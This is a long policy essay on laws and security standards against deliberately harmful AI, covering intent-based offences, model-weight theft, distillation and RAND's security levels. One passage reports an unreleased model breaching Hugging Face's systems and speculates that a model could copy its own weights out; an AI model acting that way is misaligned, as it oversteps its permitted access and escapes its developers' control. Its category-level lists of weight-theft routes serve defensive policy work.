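# Laws and standards against states and companies that deliberately build or steal harmful AI

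## Who builds or steals harmful AI on purpose, and what governments can do about it

Deliberately harmful AI is an AI system that its maker, thief or user intends to cause serious unlawful harm. The early literature calls it "malevolent AI", which is slightly misleading because the malice belongs to people, not software. Most AI regulation is written for developers who want to avoid harm but may fail through haste or ignorance. Regulators can expect a good deal of cooperation from these developers, who file reports and fix the problems that tests find. A government or company that wants to cause harm, or wants something it can get only by causing harm, will not do these things honestly.

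A state or company can build a harmful AI system, either by training one for the purpose or by altering a harmless one. It can also steal a system, or what it needs to build one, and it can use a system that it has built, stolen or rented. A single operation may involve all three, but they leave different evidence. Building happens in private and may not have harmed anyone yet, while the victim of a theft is usually a company, which may not notice. Use leaves damage, but it is often unclear who is responsible. For example, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), investigators believe that intruders used an AI-driven attack framework against an unclassified US intelligence network, and early signs point to China, though no official has confirmed this.

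Accidents fall outside the subject because nobody intended the harm. Small-scale misuse by individuals is intentional, but if a fraudster writes scam messages with a commercial chatbot, the provider can close the account and the police can make an arrest. These constraints don't apply to a state, and they apply much less to a rich company. States and individuals can use the same techniques, so the distinction depends on whether a government is behind the operation. For example, *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), a news digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, mentions an Iran-based operation that used ChatGPT to invent Western journalists, which a teenager could also do.

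### Where the question comes from

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated deliberate harm as central to AI safety when most of the field worried about design errors. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) describes eight pathways, sorted by whether a system became dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause was someone's purpose, someone's mistake, the environment, or the system's own self-modification. The pathway for deliberate harm before deployment covers military robots and cyberweapons, software that commits crimes while shielding its creator from responsibility, sabotage by insiders, and the theft or modification of code by hackers or intelligence agencies. The pathway for deliberate harm after deployment covers the corruption of a system that was safe when released. For example, a hacker could flip one sign in the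 formula that scores the success of a program for curing cancer, so that the program tries to maximise the number of cases.

Yampolskiy held that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every fault that a careless one might introduce by accident. This is a decent argument about how bad the worst case is, but not about how often it will arise, which he did not estimate. He also wrote that very little could be done until the purposeful creation of malevolent AI "is recognized as a crime". But his main examples of purposefully dangerous AI were military, so the governments that would have to write the criminal law were also buying such AI.

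In one of Yampolskiy's examples, an AI that the Islamic State designed to enforce Sharia law might work perfectly and still look malevolent in the West, just as a Western AI that enforced liberal democracy would look malevolent to the Islamic State. Yampolskiy classed this as a mistake, but it fits better as a warning about the word "unlawful", because a state that builds a system of repression can make it lawful at home with a single vote or decree.

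The argument about remedies began a year later with *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016). Computer security researchers publish attacks so that others can prepare defences. Pistono and Yampolskiy followed this practice in asking how someone would create a malevolent AI, but left out any design detail that would help a real attacker. Their list of eleven likely makers begins with militaries that want cyberweapons and robot soldiers, governments that want to control people or bring down other governments, and corporations that want a monopoly and will break the law to get it. Later entries include hackers, criminals, doomsday cults, deniers of AI risk who ignore caution to prove their point, and unethical safety researchers who need a problem to keep their funding.

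The groups that might build harmful AI are not equally serious threats. A study of how to protect models from theft by RAND, a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, 2024). Militaries, governments and large corporations can afford that, but few cults can. However, anyone who gets hold of a finished model doesn't have to pay to train it.

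Pistono and Yampolskiy named two conditions that help someone build harmful AI on purpose. One is the absence of an oversight board, a global committee of experts who would review research proposals and stop or slow the dangerous ones. A malicious group would try to keep that board from existing. It could spread conflicting information until the public thought the experts were divided, as others have done over evolution and climate change. Or it could use bribes, threats or the promise of being the first country to have the technology to persuade one government, "preferably a small one or a micro-state", to stay outside a treaty that every major nation had signed. Given how many governments there are and how many weaknesses people have, they thought it reasonable to expect at least one to stay out. They may be right, but a micro-state outside the treaty offers little beyond a legal refuge,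 and the group would still have to bring in the hardware and staff.

The other condition is closed source code. Outsiders cannot inspect proprietary software, so a malicious project can stay almost entirely hidden behind trade secrecy or "national security". The authors admitted that openness is also risky, because people who could never have written a safe system can turn its published code into a harmful one. They guessed that letting more people inspect code would help on balance, but said that the solution was unclear. It is still unclear, and it matters more now that developers publish whole trained models.

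### Guerreschi's reply

Soon after the paper appeared, Rufo Guerreschi, an organiser of the Free and Safe in Cyberspace workshops on secure computing, responded with *How to prevent malevolent and dangerous AI through standards and legislations*. Guerreschi argues that human intentions can almost never be ascertained, and that lie detectors help only partially and in limited cases. An authority looking at a dangerous project therefore cannot tell malice from recklessness, so Guerreschi concludes that malevolent AI and runaway AI, which escapes its creators' control, are "really one big problem". Guerreschi says the law should forbid certain ways of researching, developing or using AI, whatever the developer's intentions.

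Guerreschi's proposal would need clear legal definitions of two offences, "creating dangerous AI" and "creating AI dangerously". The first concerns the product and the second the process, so a laboratory could commit the second even if, by luck, its AI turned out not to be dangerous. An international standards body would set measurable requirements for the technology and for how people govern and oversee a project. Certifiers would then continuously check whether each project remained "safe enough" for society. The standards body would not require certification, but national law would either make it mandatory or deny public research money to uncertified projects. Guerreschi cites as a precedent the equipment that handles state secrets in the European Union, which must be certified, mostly under an international scheme called Common Criteria and at one of its higher levels of assurance.

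Intelligence and police agencies would find the violators. Guerreschi thinks no actor can evade every democratic nation's surveillance, because modern computing is so complex and has so many vulnerabilities that governments have planted or tolerated. An agency that found evidence of a forbidden project would ask a judge for permission to hack into it and read its communications, software and hardware designs. Treaties working through Europol or Interpol could extend this across borders.

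He also thought strict rules would be good for business. His example is American aviation, where passenger numbers rose from 5,782 in 1926, when federal safety regulation began, to 172,405 in 1929. He credits the Federal Aviation Administration, but that agency came decades later, and the regulator in 1926 was a branch of the Commerce Department. Three years of growth in a new industry that started with very few passengers is weak evidence that regulation caused the growth.

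Dropping intent from the offence would make prosecution easier, because a prosecutor would have to prove only that a project broke a rule or lacked a certificate, which is a matter of record. But an honest laboratory without its certificate would also be committing an offence. The scheme works only if several other conditions hold.

Someone has to be able to define dangerous development. Guerreschi expected evidence about safe and unsafe practice to build up, and some has, but even narrow terms take a long time to define. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would give NIST, the US standards agency, 180 days to define "AI distillation attack" with industry. American companies had begun accusing Chinese rivals of such attacks months earlier.

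Guerreschi himself partly withdrew the condition that nobody must be able to hide. In an addendum he wrote that very high security in the critical parts of AI systems might make the agencies' work "very difficult and impossible", so designers would have to build in some means of lawful access. The better a laboratory meets the security standard, the less the police can see of it unless the laboratory helps them, which a malicious one won't do.

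Finally, states have to act against themselves, because the agencies that would look for violators belong to the governments that Pistono and Yampolskiy list first among the likely makers of harmful AI. A democracy may well expose a foreign programme, but Guerreschi does not address whether its intelligence service would report its own defence ministry to a judge.

### What an actor can take and what a government can control

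The most valuable thing to steal is a finished model. It is stored as a file of numbers, called model weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model and alter it, with no provider monitoring what they do. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told US senators that a thief gets the model's abilities without needing the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The file is probably several terabytes, which makes copying it out of a company's network difficult but possible. To run the model, the thief also needs to know its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights, and needs computing power, which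 RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People can misuse these models without stealing them, and the developer cannot recall them. RAND notes that once the weights are published, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

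Chips are easier to control than files because nobody can copy a chip over a network, and they matter because training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models they cover. It is measured in FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running continuously at that speed would take just under four months. A project on that scale needs a large building, a great deal of electricity and a supplier. Stealing a chip design helps much less than stealing a model, as Toner points out, because the thief would also need a leading-edge factory, and almost all of those belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

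Most customers have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can monitor the requests, refuse some and close accounts. Toner describes the results of this monitoring as mixed, and tighter filters also block legitimate customers.

It also lets the customer collect the model's outputs and use them for distillation, in which developers train a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. They can reuse those answers indefinitely. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages for Qwen, a model from the Chinese company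 Alibaba.

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models with little objection. The dispute is over companies that violate a provider's terms by using distillation to copy a rival's abilities. Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, while Chinese officials defend it as standard practice. People also disagree about how much it helps. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor, and stresses that it cannot be used to steal a whole model, only to speed up or replace parts of training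 one.

For deliberately harmful AI, the more relevant worry is that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios said distillation can strip away guardrails. He was talking about guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", but there is also no particular reason to expect a student model to inherit its teacher's refusals to help with weapons, unless its developers train them in. Distilling a rival's chatbot to sell a cheaper one may breach a contract, and perhaps trade-secret law, without any intent to cause serious harm.

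Staff knowledge is the hardest thing to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. This know-how is valuable because better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Toner notes that such a secret may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often innocently take such secrets with them when they change employers.

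### The instruments

Governments have eight main instruments, and in 2026 several of them were in use or under discussion. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over distillation that amounts to theft. ASPI's digest reports that in November a US jury convicted the Chinese company Huawei of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and the US Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to its Entity List, which means that exports to the subsidiary need a licence that is usually refused. The same month, Australia gave its citizens the right to sue online platforms, including AI chatbots, that breach a new duty to act on foreseeable risks of harm. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) reports that California's governor proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories and "emergency brakes" for dangerous models.

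The instruments include two kinds of licence. An export licence permits its holder to send a controlled item, software or technology to a foreign destination or person, and a development licence permits its holder to train or release a model. The entries below cover both instruments that legally bind an actor and instruments that obstruct it.

| Instrument | Act it targets | Domestic company | Foreign company | State |
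|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Building, using | Yes | If it operates in the country | Its own agencies, if the law covers them |
| Security standard | Taking | Yes, as holder of the model | As a thief to keep out | As a thief to keep out |
| Criminal prosecution | Taking, using; building where a law forbids it | Yes | If its people or assets are within reach | Individual agents only |
| Export control | Building and using abroad | Yes, as seller | Yes, as buyer | Yes, as buyer |
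| Development licence and audit | Building | Yes | If it wants to sell in the country | Its own laboratories, if the law covers them |
| Liability | Using; building, once harm follows | Yes | If it has assets within reach | Rarely, because of state immunity |
| Sanctions | All three | Only for dealing with a sanctioned party | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty | Whatever the parties agree to ban | Through national law | Through its own government | Yes, if it joins |

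## Writing the prohibition: intent, purpose, effect or capability

Legislators who want to ban deliberately harmful AI must first decide what a prosecutor has to prove. They can base the offence on the maker's intent or on the system's purpose, its effects on people or its capabilities. Guerreschi wanted to ignore intention because nobody can reliably establish it. But the less a prosecutor has to prove about someone's state of mind, the more honest work the ban is likely to cover.

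### Intent: the Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) relies heavily on intent. The governor signed it on 22 June 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. It also forbids systems made "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Showing that a system treats one group worse than another does not by itself prove that intent.

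Two other bans apply only if the developer had the "sole intent" of doing what the act forbids. One protects rights under the US Constitution, and the other covers systems for producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, interprets the constitutional ban as letting a company intend the harm if it also had another reason to make the system. On that reading, the ban would rarely apply to companies, since they make nearly everything partly for money. A court might decide that profit is a motive and not an intent, but defence lawyers will certainly argue otherwise. Deleting the word "sole" would remove that argument.

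The penalties are small. A violation that the company cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000, and a continuing one up to $40,000 a day, or $14.6 million for a full year. That would hurt a start-up but is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Before suing, the attorney general must send a written notice identifying the provisions at issue and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the problem in that time and confirms this in writing, the attorney general cannot sue. This is a sensible way to treat a careless company, but a malicious one could use the 60 days to move the model and delete incriminating emails. The penalty for a false confirmation is $10,000 to $12,000.

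The act's own investigative power begins when a consumer files a complaint on the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand a "high-level description" of the system's purpose and outputs, the type of data used to train it, the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, and other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. This could work for a chatbot that urges its users to hurt themselves, because the users or their families may complain, but nobody will complain about a system they have never heard of. If every case under a law like this concerns a consumer product, that suggests the law isn't reaching secret projects.

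The attorney general also cannot collect a civil penalty over an undeployed system, though an injunction still seems possible. This protects laboratory experiments, including malicious ones, until the system is deployed. The act also excuses a defendant who discovers a violation through red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults). A company seems unlikely to discover its own intent that way, though it might discover an employee's.

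Federal law could stop enforcement altogether. In the signing statement printed with the Texas Legislature's act (2025), the governor wrote that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell state agencies to do what was necessary to keep their federal funding.

### Purpose: the UK image-generator offence

The UK uses a different test for software that generates child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Matching sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both model weights on a laptop and access to a hosted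 model. UK companies can commit the offence abroad.

A prosecutor has to show what the model is for, which might be clear from the images someone trained it on or the description they shared it under. For the person who made the model, this is close to proving intent, since people who adapt a model for some use generally intend that use. The test makes more difference to people who later possess or supply the model. If they plead ignorance, they have to prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect.

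The offence in section 77 of the same Act does depend on intent. It applies to people who provide, maintain or moderate an internet service "with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse", and the maximum sentence is ten years.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, but much of it did not take effect that day. The Act's commencement section lets the Secretary of State choose when the offence starts in England and Wales. In late August 2026, the official legislation website still listed the offence as "prospective". Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026) describes regulations of 2 September that bring the first six sections into force on 26 October, but it does not mention section 72. In October, Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) described the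 conduct as already illegal. It is therefore unclear whether the offence is in force, and a prosecutor should find the commencement order before charging anyone.

Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that the Act has a companion offence for AI generators of intimate images, and that both offences apply to companies as well as individuals. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces that the law firm DWF published in July, lists provisions on intimate-image generators among those already in force.

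### Effect and capability: the EU and California

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, lets regulators prove either purpose or effect. It forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system that manipulates or deceives people with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting their behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The word "effect" covers a company that claims it only wanted users to spend longer on its app. The Act's explanatory recitals confirm that a regulator need not show any intention to cause the harm.

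Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, a much stronger deterrent than the Texas penalties. Amendments that apply from 2 December 2026 add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. But Article 5 covers only the practices it lists, so a company whose harmful system falls outside the list does not breach it. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

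A rule based on capability or risk applies to a model because of what it could do, regardless of anyone's intent. California's legislature passed such a rule, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers of the largest models from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. One such harm was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The EU's AI Act is milder. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model and reduce the risks, but may still sell it.

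The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that monitors child sexual abuse material, wants something close to a capability rule. Free Press Journal quotes its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, as saying that companies must build "tools which cannot be abused this way". The foundation assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against just over 4,500 in all of 2025. The figures don't separate images made with purpose-built generators from those made with misused general-purpose models. The UK offence covers only purpose-built or specially adapted generators, so the share made with each matters a great deal in choosing between that offence and a capability rule.

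### One sale under four rules

Suppose a Texas company trains a model to find flaws in phone software and write code that exploits them, then sells the model to a foreign interior ministry. The ministry says it wants to test its own officials' phones, but then uses the model to read journalists' messages.

The Texas act probably wouldn't cover this sale. The model breaks into the phones itself rather than encouraging a person to commit a crime. Journalists abroad generally cannot claim rights under the US Constitution, and even if they could, violating those rights was hardly the company's sole intent.

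A broader intent offence would work better. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who make a hacking tool intending it to be used for a computer crime, and people who supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. A prosecutor would look for sales staff's emails about the journalists, or for features that only a spy would request, such as hiding from the phone's owner. Such a rule poses little risk to security researchers who work with their clients' permission, or to safety researchers who deliberately train a model to lie or write flawed code to see whether their tests catch it. But a careful company will avoid asking the ministry what it wants, and the spying may be legal under the ministry's domestic law.

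A UK-style purpose rule would forbid making something for use in breaking into phones. The prosecutor could prove that purpose without the emails, because the training data would consist largely of working attacks and the training process would have rewarded the model for successful break-ins. But a defensive security company might train an identical model to test its clients' phones. The only difference would be the clients' agreement, and the evidence of that would be in a contract rather than in the model.

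The UK image-generator offence mostly avoids this problem because child sexual abuse images have no lawful market. Its drafters still had to write defences for people investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the online-safety regulator, but they wrote no general defence for researchers. According to Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*, a digest of a news report, the government planned separately to let designated AI companies and child-safety organisations check whether models have adequate safeguards. A purpose rule for hacking models would need far wider exceptions, and the company in this example would claim one of them.

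An effect rule could apply to the sale only once harm had occurred or was clearly likely. To prove actual harm, investigators would need some of the journalists' phones and a way to connect the code on them to the company's model, and the ministry would not help. Article 5 would not apply either, because hacking is not one of its listed practices. An effect rule would not cover a deliberately flawed model while it stayed in a laboratory, but it could punish a defensive company after thieves stole its model and used it. The Texas Legislature guarded against this unfairness by excusing a defendant when another person uses its system in a forbidden way. Here the same excuse would protect the seller, because the ministry broke into the phones.

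A capability rule could apply to the company before it sold anything. Testers would give the model a set of programs with known flaws and count how many it could exploit. They wouldn't need emails or victims as evidence, but they would need access to the model, and a dishonest company could give them a weaker version. The rule would also cover the defensive company, a laboratory's deliberately flawed model if it was good enough at hacking, and many general-purpose coding models, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. A rule triggered by training compute might not cover the company, because adapting an open-weight model takes much less computing than training a new one.

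### Proving what a company meant

A company has no mind of its own, so a court has to look for its intent in the people who run it and work for it. Internal documents are usually the best evidence, especially messages about what a customer wanted or why a warning was ignored. The orders managers gave to engineers and the standing instructions engineers wrote for the model also help.

The way a company trains and tests an AI model can also provide evidence of its intent. A company that claims to have built a defensive tool will struggle to explain why it trained the model on the messaging apps that journalists use, or why it measured how long an intrusion went unnoticed. The Texas attorney general's power to demand evaluation metrics could be more useful than it looks, because people tend to measure what they care about. However, the company would be describing its own metrics, so investigators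 should also interview the engineers who ran the tests. Former employees can explain what a project's code name meant, and current employees may testify in return for leniency.

A company can defeat much of this by dividing knowledge among its staff. One team builds the part that finds flaws and believes the customers are banks. Another builds the part that hides the intrusion, supposedly for realistic security exercises. A salesperson deals with a reseller, and only the reseller talks to the ministry. No single document is then incriminating on its own, and every witness can honestly deny knowing about the journalists.

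Section 250 of the UK's 2026 Act makes it easier to hold companies criminally liable. According to Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), prosecutors can charge a company with any criminal offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Under the Act's commencement section, this took effect at the end of June 2026, two months after the Act passed. DWF still listed the corporate liability reforms as outstanding in July, but the Act's text is the better authority. If a company commits the image-generator offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

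Section 250 still requires one senior manager to have committed the offence, including having the necessary state of mind, so a company can escape liability if its senior managers have taken care not to know. American courts have gone a little further. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew and treat it as the bank's knowledge. Courts are more reluctant to do this with intention, and with some reason, since combining the intentions of people who each meant no harm doesn't produce an intention to harm.

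Legislators can make it harder to avoid liability by staying ignorant. The UK's "cause to suspect" test does this by making the supplier of an image generator explain why nothing seemed wrong. For hacking models, a law could require sellers to record who the final user is and what the model is for, and punish a false or missing record. A salesperson's failure to ask about a reseller's customer would then be evidence against the seller.

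None of this works well if the company belongs to a foreign state. The documents and witnesses are abroad, and that government can declare the evidence secret. Investigators may receive a tidy file that describes the product's defensive uses but contains no record of anyone asking who the customer is. Such a file is a reason to suspect that someone deliberately divided the knowledge, though it would rarely be enough for a conviction.

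### Whether to leave intent out

The best argument for leaving intent out of the offence is probably that a company could otherwise make its intent hard to prove by dividing knowledge among its engineers so that none of them knows the full plan. The victims of a harmful system are also no better off if its maker was merely reckless.

The usual objection is that the law is overbroad and punishes people it should leave alone. This is a serious problem in the hacking example, because defensive researchers need many of the same models as attackers. The standard reply is to exempt those researchers. An exemption for "research" brings back the question of intent, because a malicious company can call itself a security research company. It would be safer to exempt things that an inspector can check, such as working with the written permission of the system's owner, or keeping a deliberately flawed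 model on isolated machines and not supplying it to anyone.

Fair notice is also a problem. People should be able to tell whether an act is a crime before they commit it, and developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. A law could address this by punishing only what a developer does after testing the model, such as selling it or publishing its weights. That would give a secret project more time, but it is hard to justify imprisoning someone for a result they could not have predicted.

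Legal definitions can be uncertain even where the subject is familiar. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson points out that UK law has separate offences for images that look like photographs and for images that are obviously artificial. AI can now produce images between the two, so it may be unclear which offence applies. Someone with such an image at least knows that it is likely to be illegal, whereas a developer whose model is slightly better at finding flaws than the law allows may not know that the model is prohibited.

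A requirement of intent reduces this unfairness, because people usually know what they are trying to do. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, arguing that the words were too vague. The US Supreme Court upheld the rule, partly because a requirement of knowledge or intent can make up for some vagueness. Legislators who remove intent therefore have to define the forbidden system much more precisely, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

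Legislators don't have to choose one form for every penalty. The UK Act already has a five-year offence based on what a tool is for and a ten-year offence based on what a person intended. A law on hacking models could go further by letting a regulator stop a sale because of what the model can do, without accusing anyone of malice. A prosecutor who wanted to send the directors to prison would still have to prove intent, for example from internal emails.

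## Security standards to keep model weights from being stolen

A ban on building harmful AI doesn't stop someone from stealing a capable model from a company that obeys the law. The thief avoids the cost of training and can train away the model's refusals to help with weapons or hacking, and nobody can recall the copy. In March 2023, shortly after Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. Prosecutors can act only after a theft, so most of the useful work is in preventing one.

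### RAND's attackers and levels

Most later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that Sella Nevo led at RAND. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They defined five classes of attacker by the resources each can put into a single operation, from an amateur with a few spare days to a state that makes the theft a top priority.

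*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated data or networks, physical entry, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. With experts' help, it scores each route from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with it. A security level is roughly the set of measures needed against every route that scores above 1 for the matching class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

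| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, every sensitive interaction logged, outside security reviews |
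| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | A hundred people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, weights encrypted even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

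An attacker needs only one way to reach the weights, so strong security in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, strong encryption doesn't prevent theft if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure server.

To guard against unknown weaknesses, RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 100 with two layers and 1 in 10,000 with four. But this works only if the layers are independent, and a bribed administrator might have access to several of them.

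The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and wrote in 2024 that achieving it was not currently possible. RAND presented the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, which matters for legislators who want to cite them.

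### What has changed since 2024

Attackers may no longer fit RAND's classes as well as they did. RAND assumed that only states had large stocks of zero-days, software flaws unknown to the vendor. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find such flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A crime syndicate that obtained such a model could probably do some of what RAND assumed only states could do, so a company that meets SL3 may be less safe than RAND intended. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, but Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers do.

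A model might also be able to copy its own weights out of its developer's network. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model that can do this could perhaps get past its own developer's security too.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's method from protecting model weights to protecting know-how, listing 44 attack routes and defining five "insight security levels".

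SL5, the top level of the scale, now has a draft standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the first version in March, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It also plans to produce a roadmap for reaching SL5, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

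The draft puts all development of the most dangerous models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, machines can handle the weights directly only in "weight enclaves". Each enclave sits in one building and runs only tested and signed code. A physical limit on the outgoing connection should stop anyone from sending the weights out, even if every other defence has failed. Staff have to carry any data above that limit on encrypted drives.

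Current hardware can't meet some of the SL5 requirements. An SL5 chip should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it, but Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on that computer's main processor. Commercial chip security also generally isn't designed to stop physical attacks. The researchers warn that such features take years to develop, so a company can't wait until it needs them to order them.

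### What developers promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections alone. It designed the security part of ASL-3 against non-state attackers. In May 2025, eight days before first applying the standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed its scope to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. RAND's SL4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

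Anthropic's stated reason is that overall risk depends on every developer, so a company that pauses to add protections may hand the lead to a less careful one. This is a reasonable argument about pausing but a weaker one about security. If Anthropic's model is well ahead of its rivals', better security at Anthropic protects that model from theft whatever the rivals do. The argument is stronger when several companies have equally good models, because a spy can then target the one with the weakest security.

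Anthropic promises "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. It also promises to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff. At least one outside expert will review its reports on this. The recommendations for the industry go further and would restrict even a malicious chief executive.

OpenAI mostly commits to having certain controls rather than to stopping a given class of attacker. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, monitoring and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights. Outside assessors check the security programme under SOC 2 Type II, an audit of whether a company's controls worked as described over a period. The audit is useful evidence that the controls exist, but it doesn't test whether a foreign intelligence service could defeat them.

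OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, while it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI said it had begun using isolated test environments and stronger encryption of weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was rewriting the framework that month.

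Google DeepMind has explicitly used RAND's scale to set its security targets. Nevo reports that in 2025 the company planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 doesn't cover insiders or crime syndicates. In its 2025 frameworks, the company recommended up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google's actual security may be much better than its target, but outsiders can hold it only to the target. In its own 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous category of model against hacking as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which leaves Meta to decide how much security it can afford.

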